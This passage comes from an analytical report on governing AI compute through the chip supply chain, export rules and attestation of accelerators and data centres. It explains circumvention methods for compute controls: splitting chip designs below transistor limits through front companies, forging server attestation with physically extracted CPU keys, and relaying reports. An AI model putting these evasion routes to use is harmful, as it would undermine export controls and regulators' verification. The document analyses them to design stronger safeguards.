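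## Who controls each layer of the supply chain

The Chip Security Act would let the Commerce Department choose the mechanism, but a company would have to build it. The choice of company depends on the layer, and some layers have only one or two candidates.

### Firms and countries

The table lists the firms that would have to act at each layer. A foundry is a factory that makes chips other companies have designed. The shares come from TrendForce for foundries, Counterpoint Research for memory, IDC for Ethernet switches, Synergy Research Group for cloud and Epoch AI for accelerators. The figures for management controllers, servers and schedulers are the companies' own claims. Most of the figures date from 2025, and the memory shares change especially quickly.

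| Layer | Main firms | Share | Home country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundries | TSMC, Samsung, SMIC | TSMC 71%, Samsung 6.8%, SMIC 5.1% of all foundry revenue; TSMC about 90% of the most advanced chips on common estimates | Taiwan, South Korea, China |
| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Micron, Samsung | 62%, 21%, 17% | South Korea, United States |
| Accelerator design | NVIDIA, Google, Amazon, AMD, Huawei | NVIDIA over 60% of the world's AI computing capacity | United States, China |
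| Scale-up switches | NVIDIA and Google, each for its own chips; Broadcom | Follows the accelerator | United States |
| Network chips | NVIDIA, Broadcom, AMD | NVIDIA about a quarter of data-centre Ethernet switch revenue | United States |
| Management controllers | ASPEED, Nuvoton | ASPEED about 70% | Taiwan |
| Server assembly | Foxconn, Quanta, Dell, Super Micro | Foxconn about 40% of AI servers | Taiwan, United States |
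| Schedulers | SchedMD (Slurm), the Kubernetes project | Slurm runs on more than half of the 100 fastest supercomputers | United States, but anyone may copy the code |
| Cloud | Amazon, Microsoft, Google | 29%, 20%, 13% | United States |

### Measuring concentration

Economists usually measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squared market shares:

H = s₁² + s₂² + s₃² + …

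The Herfindahl-Hirschman index measures market concentration by adding up the squares of firms' percentage shares. A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000, and a market of ten equal firms scores 1,000. American competition authorities consider a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800.

For foundries, the squares of the three shares in the table sum to 5,041 + 46 + 26 = 5,113, and the smaller firms add less than 90 points. For cloud, the squares sum to 841 + 400 + 169 = 1,410, and the smaller firms add at most about 150. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, about two for foundries and six or seven for cloud.

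On this measure, a regulator would have a much easier time with foundries. But a government also cares how much of a layer comes under its own law, not only how many firms it has to deal with. The three largest cloud companies are all American and together have 62 percent of the market. Counted as one bloc, they contribute 62² = 3,844 points to the index, so the cloud looks fairly competitive by company but highly concentrated by country. The index for memory also rises, from 4,574 by company to 6,682 by country, because two of the three makers are Korean.

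### The argument from concentration

Petrie and Aarne call the accelerator supply chain highly concentrated and give this as one reason to build guarantees around accelerators. Spelled out, the argument has three premises:

1. A few firms make the layer.
2. Governments can make those firms comply.
3. Users can't switch to a supplier outside the rule.

If all three are true, a rule imposed on a handful of companies applies to almost everybody who uses the layer.

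A few firms run the foundries and make the memory and management controllers. Accelerator design is less concentrated, because the largest buyers, such as Google and Amazon, increasingly design their own. Slurm, the job scheduler, also comes from few firms, but that doesn't help a regulator, because an operator who has a copy of the code doesn't need them.

**Governments can make those firms comply.** Most of the manufacturing happens outside the United States, but American law applies to much of it. Under the foreign direct product rule, the American government claims authority over goods made abroad with American technology. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* explains that this can include an item with no American parts that never enters the United States, if its maker used American-designed equipment. In December 2024 BIS, which had concentrated on processors, extended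 its controls to high-bandwidth memory.

The rule works because foundries depend on an equally concentrated group of toolmakers. TSMC and Samsung rely heavily on tools from three American companies, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA (Liu, 2025, *How the US exerts controls over foreign chipmakers in China*). In 2025 Washington revoked the permission that had let TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix send such tools freely to their Chinese plants. SK Hynix was then making about 35 percent of its DRAM, the ordinary working memory in computers, in China. The Commerce Department said it would license the plants to keep running but not to expand or upgrade.

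The United States can also put pressure on foreign companies by threatening their access to American customers. In 1987 it emerged that a Toshiba subsidiary had sold high-tech equipment to the Soviet Union. The Senate voted to bar Toshiba from selling in the United States for at least two years, and Toshiba's chairman and president resigned within hours, according to Observer's *Jensen Huang's Exit Silences the Loudest Voice in U.S.-China Chip Policy* (2026).

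These cases show that a government can make a firm refuse an order or stop a shipment. They are weaker evidence that it could make a firm design, test and maintain a control that its customers don't want. Officials can easily check whether a firm has refused an order, but a firm could comply with a design mandate slowly or badly without openly breaking the law.

The premise that users can't switch suppliers is weak for management controllers, despite ASPEED's 70 percent share, because operators whose servers use plug-in modules can replace the controller without replacing the server. The premise is much stronger for accelerators, at least for now. Developers have years of code written for NVIDIA's software, and rival chips need the same scarce foundry capacity and memory. China is the main test of whether users can switch, because the American government has been cutting off Chinese companies'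 supply since 2022.

### Commercial interests and Chinese alternatives

Concentration leaves a regulator with fewer firms to persuade, but a company with a dominant product has the money and access to resist regulation. Observer credits Huang's lobbying with helping to reverse a ban on NVIDIA's chip sales to China in 2025. That December, President Trump announced that NVIDIA could sell its H200 there in return for a 25 percent payment to the government.

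In the three months to 26 July 2026, customers headquartered in China brought NVIDIA $7.9 billion, or about 8 percent of its revenue. At that rate, they would bring in nearly $32 billion a year, which is worth lobbying for, but NVIDIA could survive without it. The larger risk for NVIDIA is that buyers elsewhere start to distrust its chips. A control that applied to every maker at once would remove some of the commercial objection, because no rival could advertise a chip without it.

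Chinese companies could supply accelerators without an American control, since Huawei designs them, SMIC manufactures them, and neither would have to include one. It is hard to tell how far Chinese buyers have switched. Huang has said that NVIDIA's share of the Chinese market fell from 95 percent to zero in 2025. But Voice of America's *Законодавці США посилюють контроль за діяльністю Nvidia* describes a Reuters analysis of more than 150 Chinese documents, which found over $3 billion of planned or existing projects that depend on restricted NVIDIA processors, a sum that includes buildings and power supply as well as chips. The $7.9 billion doesn't show how far buyers have switched either, because a company headquartered in China can install chips in another country.

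If buyers are still going to that much trouble, the domestic chips are probably not good enough, or there aren't enough of them. That supports the third premise today, but it is weak evidence about 2030. Chips with a control built into the die would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to replace older ones, and Chinese makers could use that time to catch up. An unpopular control would also give buyers a reason to wait for Chinese chips.

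### The November 2026 rule on foundries

The remote-access rule of November 2026 also contains the clearest use of supply-chain concentration in law so far. As National Law Review points out, a Chinese company that couldn't buy advanced chips could rent or smuggle them, but it could also design its own and have a foreign foundry make them.

Thousands of companies design chips, but very few foundries can make the advanced ones. American officials therefore placed the due diligence duty on the foundries and on the packaging companies that assemble and test finished chips. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which set up the scheme, explains why asking the designer wasn't enough. Designers could misstate a chip's performance, and contracts could prevent a foundry from examining the design. A designer could also order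 a less powerful die and have another company package it into a more powerful chip.

BIS therefore based the rule on two facts that are hard to hide: the manufacturing process, which the foundry knows, and the number of transistors, which the foundry and the packager can check together. Since November a foundry has had to treat an order roughly like this:

1. If the order is for a logic chip made with a 16/14-nanometre process or anything more advanced, the foundry starts by presuming that it is a restricted data-centre chip.
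2. If the designer is on BIS's approved list, or meets its criteria for an "authorised" designer, the designer's own statement can overcome the presumption.
3. Otherwise, the foundry checks where the designer and its ultimate parent company are based. If either is in China, Russia or another country in certain export-control groups, or in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, no other route is open.
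4. For designers elsewhere, the foundry can still rely on its own check, or that of an approved packager, that the finished chip has fewer than a set number of transistors, normally 30 billion.
5. If the chip is restricted and the designer is neither approved nor authorised, the foundry needs a licence to ship it anywhere in the world.

Before November, the check in step 4 was also available to designers in the countries listed in step 3. *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려* (이, 2026) describes the scheme that BIS wanted to stop. Chinese investors set up a front company in Southeast Asia, split a chip design so that each piece stays below the transistor limit, and order the pieces from a Korean or Taiwanese foundry. An 80-billion-transistor chip like the H100 could be split into three dies of about 27 billion transistors each.

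Six of the 24 approved packagers worldwide are Korean, including Samsung. According to Baker McKenzie, foundries that make restricted chips for authorised designers must also report to the government, which gives officials information about companies not yet on the approved list.

The side effects are large because the 16/14-nanometre process is about ten years old and common in phones, televisions and cars. The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026) relays a Nikkei Asia report that TSMC had held several shipments for both Chinese and non-Chinese designers while it reviewed them. TSMC hasn't confirmed this, and nobody has reported how many shipments it held. Israeli designers can't qualify as authorised, according to Holland & Knight, so those without approval faced immediate disruption. In April, BIS extended the deadline to apply for approved status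 to 31 December 2026, and designers who apply may then count as authorised for 180 days.

The first two premises hold up well for chip fabrication. A few foundries make the chips, and one of them apparently changed its behaviour within days of a foreign government issuing a rule. The third premise holds only for customers who can't use SMIC.

A government could go further and approve only designers that put a licensing circuit on every chip. The current rule does not require this, and foundries would be poor at checking such circuits. They can count transistors, but BIS says it is hard to judge a chip's performance from the design file. It would be harder still to tell whether a security circuit guards every path through the chip. Another body would have to examine the design, and the foundry would then confirm that it was making the approved version.

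### NVIDIA and the scheduler

NVIDIA now supplies accelerators, their firmware, drivers, scale-up switches, network cards and a leading scheduler. In December 2025 it announced that it had acquired SchedMD, the main developer of the Slurm scheduler. A year earlier it completed its purchase of Run:ai, an Israeli company whose software shares out GPUs on Kubernetes clusters.

One agreement with NVIDIA could conveniently give a regulator a licence check in the firmware, a limit in the switch and a default setting in Slurm that reports GPU-hours. But NVIDIA has far less control over Slurm than over the firmware. Any site can edit Slurm, and NVIDIA has promised to keep it open-source and usable with other makers' hardware. Buying Slurm's developer gives NVIDIA influence over what most sites install by default, but it doesn't let NVIDIA impose those defaults on an operator who objects.

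### A single point of failure

If one company serves so many layers, one bribed employee, software error or government order could affect all of them. This risk became less hypothetical on 8 November 2026, when NVIDIA's board announced an independent investigation into reports that Huang had been "the target of a foreign intelligence effort", according to The Vanguard USA's *Jensen Huang Resigns as Nvidia CEO; Colette Kress Is Interim* (2026). He resigned as chief executive three days later, before he testified to the Senate in December.

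The reports concern contacts with an executive at Megaspeed, an NVIDIA customer, and do not involve NVIDIA's signing keys. China denies the allegation, and the US attorney general said on 12 November that the Justice Department had not established whether the executive was a spy. Observer notes that neither Huang nor NVIDIA faces an accusation like the one against Toshiba. Still, a foreign intelligence service would need to succeed at only one company, NVIDIA, to defeat a control on most of the world's accelerators.

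Spreading the work among more suppliers would help, but it would weaken the first premise, since a regulator would have more firms to supervise. It would be better to keep the few suppliers and divide authority over each control, so that no single company can change it alone. Dividing authority wouldn't protect against physical disruption, such as a war or a major earthquake in Taiwan, which could stop the supply of new accelerators and of any guarantee processors made there.

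### The dispute over hidden access

Foreign buyers worry about deliberate misuse as well as accidents. China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, summoned NVIDIA over the H20 chip in July 2025. It cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features on exported chips and asked the company for supporting documents. NVIDIA denied that its chips have back doors, and neither side published technical evidence.

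The regulator also had a commercial motive, since China wants its companies to buy domestic chips. But even if a denial is sincere, outsiders can't confirm that NVIDIA's mostly closed firmware contains no hidden access, and a later update could add it. A foreign buyer would therefore need some assurance about future updates too.

Even NVIDIA's location software has revived the suspicion. TRT World reports that the same regulator questioned whether such features could give the United States access to secure systems. Security specialists told the outlet that a location check can work without exposing customers' data. They are probably right, but a buyer who can't inspect the implementation can't confirm that it works that way.

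### Open designs

One remedy is to publish the design. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, argue that commercial security parts are a poor basis for a treaty, because makers rush them to market and buyers can't judge them. They suggest open projects such as OpenTitan (a security chip) and seL4 (an operating-system core) as possible starting points.

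Publication alone may not be enough. Aarne and Petrie mention long-standing speculation that the US National Security Agency planted subtle weaknesses in two published encryption standards. They therefore propose that rival governments design the parts together and justify each choice, so that a choice with no good technical reason would stand out. This should work better for code and circuits than for seals, because the science of physical protection is less developed and offers fewer ways to prove a design correct.

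If rivals can't cooperate even that far, each could supply its own guarantee processor. The accelerator would run only when both processors gave the same answer, so a back door in one wouldn't be enough to bypass the check. The component that compares the answers would also need protection, perhaps from two nested enclosures, one made by each side. Aarne and Petrie accept that this might double the cost of the security parts, for example from 5 to 10 percent of the cost of the chip. Either side could also stop the other's chips by building a processor that gives a different answer.

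### Updates that several parties approve

An open design still needs updates, and whoever approves them can change the rules. Petrie and Aarne want a guarantee processor to accept an update only if enough named parties have signed it. Different kinds of update could need different signatories. For example, a security repair might need fewer than a new limit on training.

Suppose there are five approvers: two from an American-led bloc, two from a Chinese-led bloc and one neutral. If an update needs *k* signatures, 6 − *k* refusals block it.

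| Signatures needed | Who can impose an update | Who can block one |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Either bloc with the neutral party | Either bloc with the neutral party |
| 4 | Both blocs together, or one bloc with the neutral party and one defector | Either bloc alone |
| 5 | Only all five | Any single approver |

Requiring four signatures looks like the best choice for rivals, since neither bloc can change the rules against the other's wishes. But either could block a repair that both need. This matters more if updates expire, because refusing to renew them could stop the chips. Aarne and Petrie suggest a baseline set of rules for the devices to fall back on.

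Dalrymple (2025), in *flexHEG*, divides the powers differently. The owner should be able to trust that no future update will expose or alter its data, while the governing authority may stop certain computations, but only under published rules. The device should also work at a site where data can physically flow in but not out. That would answer much of the Chinese regulator's worry about surveillance, since the device couldn't send out reports on its owner. The worry about a remote shutdown would remain, and the owner would have to rely on the rules being public and on the approvers to prevent misuse.

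Dalrymple would let the approvers vote to change their own membership, so one country could start the scheme and others could join without new hardware. An update could also permanently bar certain future rules. For instance, the founding country could give up the power to stop clusters below a certain size, which a foreign buyer might find more convincing than a promise.

Dalrymple also wants it to be possible to change the rules as often as every ten minutes in an emergency. Rival governments are unlikely to negotiate that fast, so they would have to agree on emergency rules beforehand or let a smaller group sign them. A smaller group would bring back the problem that shared approval was supposed to solve.

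None of this protects against a factory that secretly alters the guarantee processor before anybody signs an update. Aarne and Petrie therefore include oversight of production in their plan. Since a guarantee processor doesn't need to be fast, a country without the most advanced foundries could probably still make its own.

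## Combining trust across chip, server and data centre

A regulator checking a training run may need to know that a certain job ran on certain accelerators, in a certain server, at an approved site. No single component can sign that whole statement. A verifier has to combine several smaller statements signed by different parties and check that they all describe the same machine.

### Five links

The first link is the device key that NVIDIA burns into the GPU's fuses. A valid signature from that key shows that the statement came from a genuine NVIDIA chip, unless somebody has extracted the key.

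The second link is the signed firmware measurement, which the verifier compares with a list of expected values that NVIDIA supplies.

Neither link shows who controls the GPU, because the GPU's work comes from the host CPU. Under confidential computing, the driver runs inside a confidential virtual machine, which the CPU shields from the server's operator. The third link is an encrypted session between that driver and the GPU. The CPU signs its own report on the virtual machine's software, and the CPU's maker, Intel or AMD, vouches for that signature. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, the company's attestation service checks the CPU and GPU reports together. The owner of the job releases secrets, such as the key that decrypts a model, only after that check.

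The fourth link is membership of a rack, and the fifth is the site.

| Link | What the verifier learns | Who vouches |
|---|---|---|
| Device key | A genuine GPU made this statement | NVIDIA, which installed the key |
| Firmware measurement | The GPU started with approved firmware | NVIDIA, which supplies the expected values |
| CPU-to-GPU session | Known software in this server controls this GPU | Intel or AMD for the CPU, NVIDIA for the GPU |
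| Rack membership | These GPUs, CPUs and network cards form one protected system | NVIDIA, on its newest racks |
| Site identity | The server is in a known data centre | Nobody, in ordinary attestation |

To name the job as well, the protected software has to keep signed records of what it loaded, as described earlier for training runs.

The reports also have to be tied together, because an operator could submit a genuine GPU report from one machine and a genuine CPU report from another. Both signatures would be valid even though the chips don't work together. Sending the same fresh random number to both chips doesn't prevent this, since the operator can forward it to two machines. One solution is for the software in the virtual machine to check the GPU over the encrypted session before accepting it. The CPU's report then covers the code that did the checking.

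### Chains and independent checks

The claim is false if any one of the five links fails. Suppose an attacker has a 10 percent chance of breaking each link, and the risks are independent. The chance that three links all hold is then 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 73 percent, and the chance that all five hold is 59 percent. For all five to have a 90 percent chance of holding, each link would need about a 98 percent chance.

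Independent checks, by contrast, make cheating harder. If three independent checks test the same claim, and a cheater beats each of them 10 percent of the time, the cheater beats all three only 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.1 percent of the time.

That figure holds only if the checks are separate. If all three accept anything signed with one key, and the cheater has a 10 percent chance of stealing that key, the chance of beating all three is also 10 percent. Even a shared weakness that defeats all three checks 1 percent of the time raises the total risk to about 1.1 percent, eleven times the risk with no overlap.

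A shared weakness does much less harm in a chain. If three links are each 90 percent likely to be sound and fail independently, the whole chain is 73 percent likely to be sound. If the only risk to the links were that somebody had compromised NVIDIA, they would all fail together, and the figure would be 90 percent. So it isn't a problem in itself that NVIDIA vouches for most of the links, but its signatures on the key, the firmware and the rack are not independent confirmations of one another.

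The two arrangements also call for different improvements. With five links that are each 90 percent reliable, the chain fails 41 percent of the time. Raising one link to 99 percent cuts that to 35 percent. Adding an independent inspection that catches 80 percent of false claims instead cuts the share that gets through to about 8 percent.

### What confidential computing costs

The middle of the chain depends on confidential computing, which slows the GPUs by encrypting what enters and leaves them: data from the CPU, instructions to start each piece of work, and traffic over NVLink. The arithmetic itself is nearly unaffected. Phala's *TEE is Really Fast on Nvidia Blackwell* (2026) reports that matrix multiplication on Blackwell B300 GPUs ran at 99.8 percent of normal speed.

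The most detailed measurements come from *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026), which compares the same jobs on the same server with confidential computing on and off. Both authors work at Confidential.ai, which presumably benefits from low overhead figures, but they also published the unfavourable results.

| Job on B200 GPUs | Cost of protection |
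|---|---|
| One GPU answering queries, standard software | 34 to 39% less output |
| One GPU answering queries, adapted software | Usually under 1% less, 6.5% at worst |
| Four GPUs, long answers | About 1.5% less |
| Eight GPUs, long answers | About 3% less |
| Eight GPUs, short answers | About 14% less |
| Eight GPUs, training | Steps take 11 to 13% longer, or 24% with 8-bit numbers |

The large single-GPU loss is mostly a software problem. Each instruction to start a kernel takes about 12 microseconds longer under protection. One popular serving program sent about 185 of these instructions for every step of writing an answer, which added 2.3 milliseconds to steps that had taken 4.5. Bundling the instructions removes most of this delay. The protection also makes the GPU wait while the CPU collects each result, and a software change fixes that too.

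Encrypting NVLink reduced the bandwidth between GPUs by 11 to 18 percent, and software can't remove that loss. It affects training most because training chips exchange so much data.

In NVIDIA's own tests on eight-GPU B300 servers, protection reduced output by 1 to 7.5 percent, depending on the load. The company advertises "98%" of normal performance, which is close to the best of those results.

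Older figures show much larger slowdowns. Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues tested an H100 that kept swapping models in and out of memory (*Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, 2025). Throughput was 45 to 70 percent higher without protection, mainly because protection meant encrypting each model on its way to the GPU. *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (2025) reports that training steps on four GPUs took 8.7 times as long on average with protection. GPT-2-XL was 41.6 times slower, and still three times slower after tuning.

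I would treat the four-GPU figures with caution. Verma and Drean (2026), in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, found only one earlier paper on several GPUs of that generation, probably this study, and note that it used an emulated driver. However, they have a commercial interest, since their company, Tinfoil, runs AI models under this protection.

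An extra 11 to 13 percent would add 32 to 38 days to the 289-day training run. This increase is well above the 5 percent that Petrie and Aarne guess developers would accept to satisfy a regulation.

The real figure for 10,000 chips could be higher, because Asad and Grunseid tested a single server. With protection on, a network card can't read the GPU's memory directly, so data for another server has to pass through the CPUs at both ends. The protected path between CPU and GPU carries about 10 gigabytes per second, a tenth of what an 800-gigabit network card can. In the earlier example, each GPU took 0.3 seconds to send 28 gigabytes of gradients after a ten-second training step. On the protected path it would take 2.8 seconds.

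Confidential computing also hides information from a regulator. It disables detailed profiling of the GPU's kernels, because the profiler could be used to spy on protected data. Asad and Grunseid could still read power draw and utilisation, but confidential computing changed those readings. On one busy GPU with standard software, power fell from 687 to 543 watts because the chip spent more time waiting. A classifier that learned from unprotected GPUs to recognise AI training might need new examples.

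### From one server to the whole rack

Blackwell's protection covers up to eight GPUs in one server. It doesn't seem to extend in the same way to NVIDIA's 72-GPU Blackwell racks, because they use the company's Grace CPU. NVIDIA lists confidential computing as supported on Vera, the successor to Grace, but not on Grace, so the CPU's half of the third link is missing.

The Vera Rubin rack is meant to fix this. NVIDIA says it joins the CPUs, the GPUs and the links between them into a single trusted execution environment. Its attestation service can compare the CPUs, GPUs, network cards, firmware, drivers and running job with expected values. The rack also supports a new standard for connecting devices securely to a confidential virtual machine. Asad and Grunseid expect that standard to let network cards reach GPU memory directly again, if both the card and the GPU support it.

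NVIDIA promises near-normal speed for the rack, but no one seems to have measured it independently yet. The attestation is also hard to organise. A June 2026 talk about NVIDIA's plans, listed by CC Summit (2026), named the challenge of checking dozens of GPUs, CPUs and switches as one system. One rack has 108 main processors (72 GPUs and 36 CPUs), plus switches and network cards. If each processor had a one-in-1,000 chance of failing its check for an innocent reason, such as outdated firmware, about 10 percent of racks would fail at each start.

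NVIDIA supplies the keys and the expected values, and it also runs the checking service. It offers a version of the service for sites without an outside connection, so a regulator could perhaps run its own checker. That would protect against accidental or deliberate errors in NVIDIA's service, but the regulator would still rely on NVIDIA's expected values.

If a chip can't attest for itself, another device could do it. In *Confidential Computing with Heterogeneous Devices at Cloud-Scale*, Dhar, Sridhara and colleagues designed a security controller that sits between older accelerators and the rest of the data centre, attests for them and filters their traffic. In their tests, the average overhead was 1.5 to 5 percent. This would help cover old chips that a rule might otherwise miss, but the controller's maker would also have to be trusted. Someone could also bypass the controller by wiring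 the accelerators directly to each other, so the design places them inside a secure physical perimeter.

### A strong chip in a weak server

In 2025, researchers with physical access to servers used less than $1,000 of equipment to extract attestation keys from Intel processors. Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025) say in *Proof of Cloud* that the attack also affects Intel's current confidential virtual machines.

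Intel and AMD do not claim to protect against this kind of tampering, which requires physical access, but an operator bound by a rule on computing has that access.

An operator with a stolen CPU key could sign a false report about the server's software and present it alongside a genuine report from the GPU. The verifier would correctly conclude that the GPU was real and ran approved firmware, but would also wrongly believe that approved software was in control. Any signed record of the training run could then not be trusted, because that software was supposed to write it.

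Suppose the CPU link has only a 30 percent chance of holding against such an operator. Even if every other link were perfect, the whole claim would have the same 30 percent chance, and a better GPU would not raise it.

A verifier can limit the damage by counting the processor identifiers in Intel's reports, since each processor has a unique one. Ten thousand GPUs at eight per server need 1,250 servers, so the verifier should expect at least 1,250 different identifiers, and one stolen key couldn't be used to forge reports for all of them. Intel could also revoke a key it knew to be stolen, but an operator who extracted a key from its own server has no reason to report it.

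Where they have the choice, regulators should also prefer rules that need a shorter chain of trust, even if a longer chain could provide more detail. An operating licence that the GPU's own firmware checks doesn't depend on the CPU, so it would survive this attack. A claim about which model the GPU trained usually does depend on the CPU.

### Vouching for the building

One answer to physical attacks is to show that the server is somewhere such attacks are unlikely. Ordinary attestation can't show this. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* says the protection applies wherever the platform is, and presents this as an advantage. It is one for customers, but it also means a verifier can receive equally valid reports from a server in a locked data centre and one on an attacker's workbench.

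Rezabek and colleagues propose using a second source of evidence, the Trusted Platform Module (TPM). This small security chip, found in many servers, records which software the server started with and signs the record. In their design, the cloud provider issues the certificate for the TPM's key, and so vouches that the TPM is in its own data centre.

1. The verifier sends a fresh random number and asks the confidential virtual machine for two reports.
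2. The CPU signs a report on the virtual machine, which leads back to Intel.
3. The TPM, or a software version of it that the provider runs, signs a record of how the virtual machine started. This leads back to the cloud provider.
4. Both reports contain fingerprints of some of the same start-up code. The verifier, or software inside the virtual machine, checks that they match.
5. If the customer runs its own software underneath the virtual machine, a further step is needed. The server locks the key that signs the second report to the exact software it started, and the CPU's report includes a fingerprint of that key.

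Step 5 prevents an operator from running the job at home and passing off a second report from an uncompromised cloud machine as its own. Rezabek and colleagues built a prototype on Google Cloud and proved in a formal model that the combination resists such relays, even when the operator controls all the host software.

The proof assumes that the provider doesn't tamper with its own machines. Rezabek and colleagues argue that a cloud company would lose far more in reputation and future business than it could gain from an attack. They also assume that nobody altered the server before it arrived and that its sensitive keys are erased when it leaves. They say that if the link to the site fails, the customer still has the ordinary protection of confidential computing, but the physical attacks defeated that protection.

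The argument about reputation works well if the rule applies to a cloud customer. A start-up in Singapore could show a regulator that its job ran on Google's machines, and Google has little reason to help the start-up cheat. If the rule applies to Google, however, Google would be certifying its own compliance. Someone else would then have to vouch for the data centre. An inspectorate, for example, could register each server's security chip after seeing it installed.

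The certificate also identifies the provider's hardware, but that may not be enough to identify the country. An export rule would need certificates that name the data centre, or the timing checks discussed earlier. Timing checks work well with the provider's certificate, because they show roughly how far away a chip's key is but not who has custody of it, which the certificate shows.

The prototype covers the CPU but not the accelerators, so a verifier would still need the encrypted session between each server's virtual machine and its GPUs to claim that 1,000 particular GPUs were at the site. Site binding lengthens the chain of trust, but it can greatly strengthen the CPU link, which was the weakest.

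### Adding inspectors and sensors

Harack and colleagues think that every verification tool is imperfect and that states should combine tools with different weaknesses. For data centres, they mainly propose installing simple, purpose-built verification hardware at each site and setting up a data centre, verified by both sides, where the two sides can run checks on sensitive data without revealing it to each other. They think that rules on data-centre computing are not verifiable today but could be after about five years of serious effort.

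Sensors and inspections are useful because they don't depend on the keys in the chain. Suppose an operator claims that 10,000 Rubin GPUs are running at a site in Malaysia, when they are in another country and the reports are forged. A cluster of that size should be using about 25 megawatts, and a meter that the verifier owns would show that the Malaysian site isn't using that much. An inspector could also ask to see 60 GPUs chosen at random.

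The same meter would be of little use if the operator ran a different job on the right GPUs at the right site, because the building would use about as much electricity as expected. A clamp meter on the supply cables might detect the change, and so might a re-run of part of the declared job. Before multiplying probabilities, a verifier therefore has to work out which false claims each check could detect, because combining two checks doesn't help against a false claim that both would miss.

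Independence is also easy to lose. If the power readings and the inspector's list of serial numbers both come from the operator's management software, altering one database could falsify both. The verifier needs its own meter and should get the list from the chipmaker's sales records.

More checks also mean more false alarms. Suppose each of three independent checks wrongly flags an honest site 3 percent of the time and misses a cheater 10 percent of the time. The combined error rates depend on how many alarms the verifier requires before acting.

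| Alarms needed before acting | Honest sites wrongly accused | Cheaters who escape |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of three | 8.7% | 0.1% |
| Any two | 0.3% | 2.8% |
| All three | 0.003% | 27% |

Requiring all three alarms turns the independent checks back into a chain, because a cheater then needs to beat only one of them. The 27 percent is 100 percent minus the 73 percent calculated for three links in series. One alarm is probably enough for a first response, such as a phone call or a request for documents. Refusing a licence to a whole data centre might justify waiting for two.

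The two sides of a treaty may disagree about how many alarms are enough, and each may suspect the other's sensors. The shared data centre that Harack and colleagues propose could help, since both governments could examine its hardware before using it to check the evidence. They would have to verify one building very thoroughly, which should be easier than doing the same for every site where a developer trains models.
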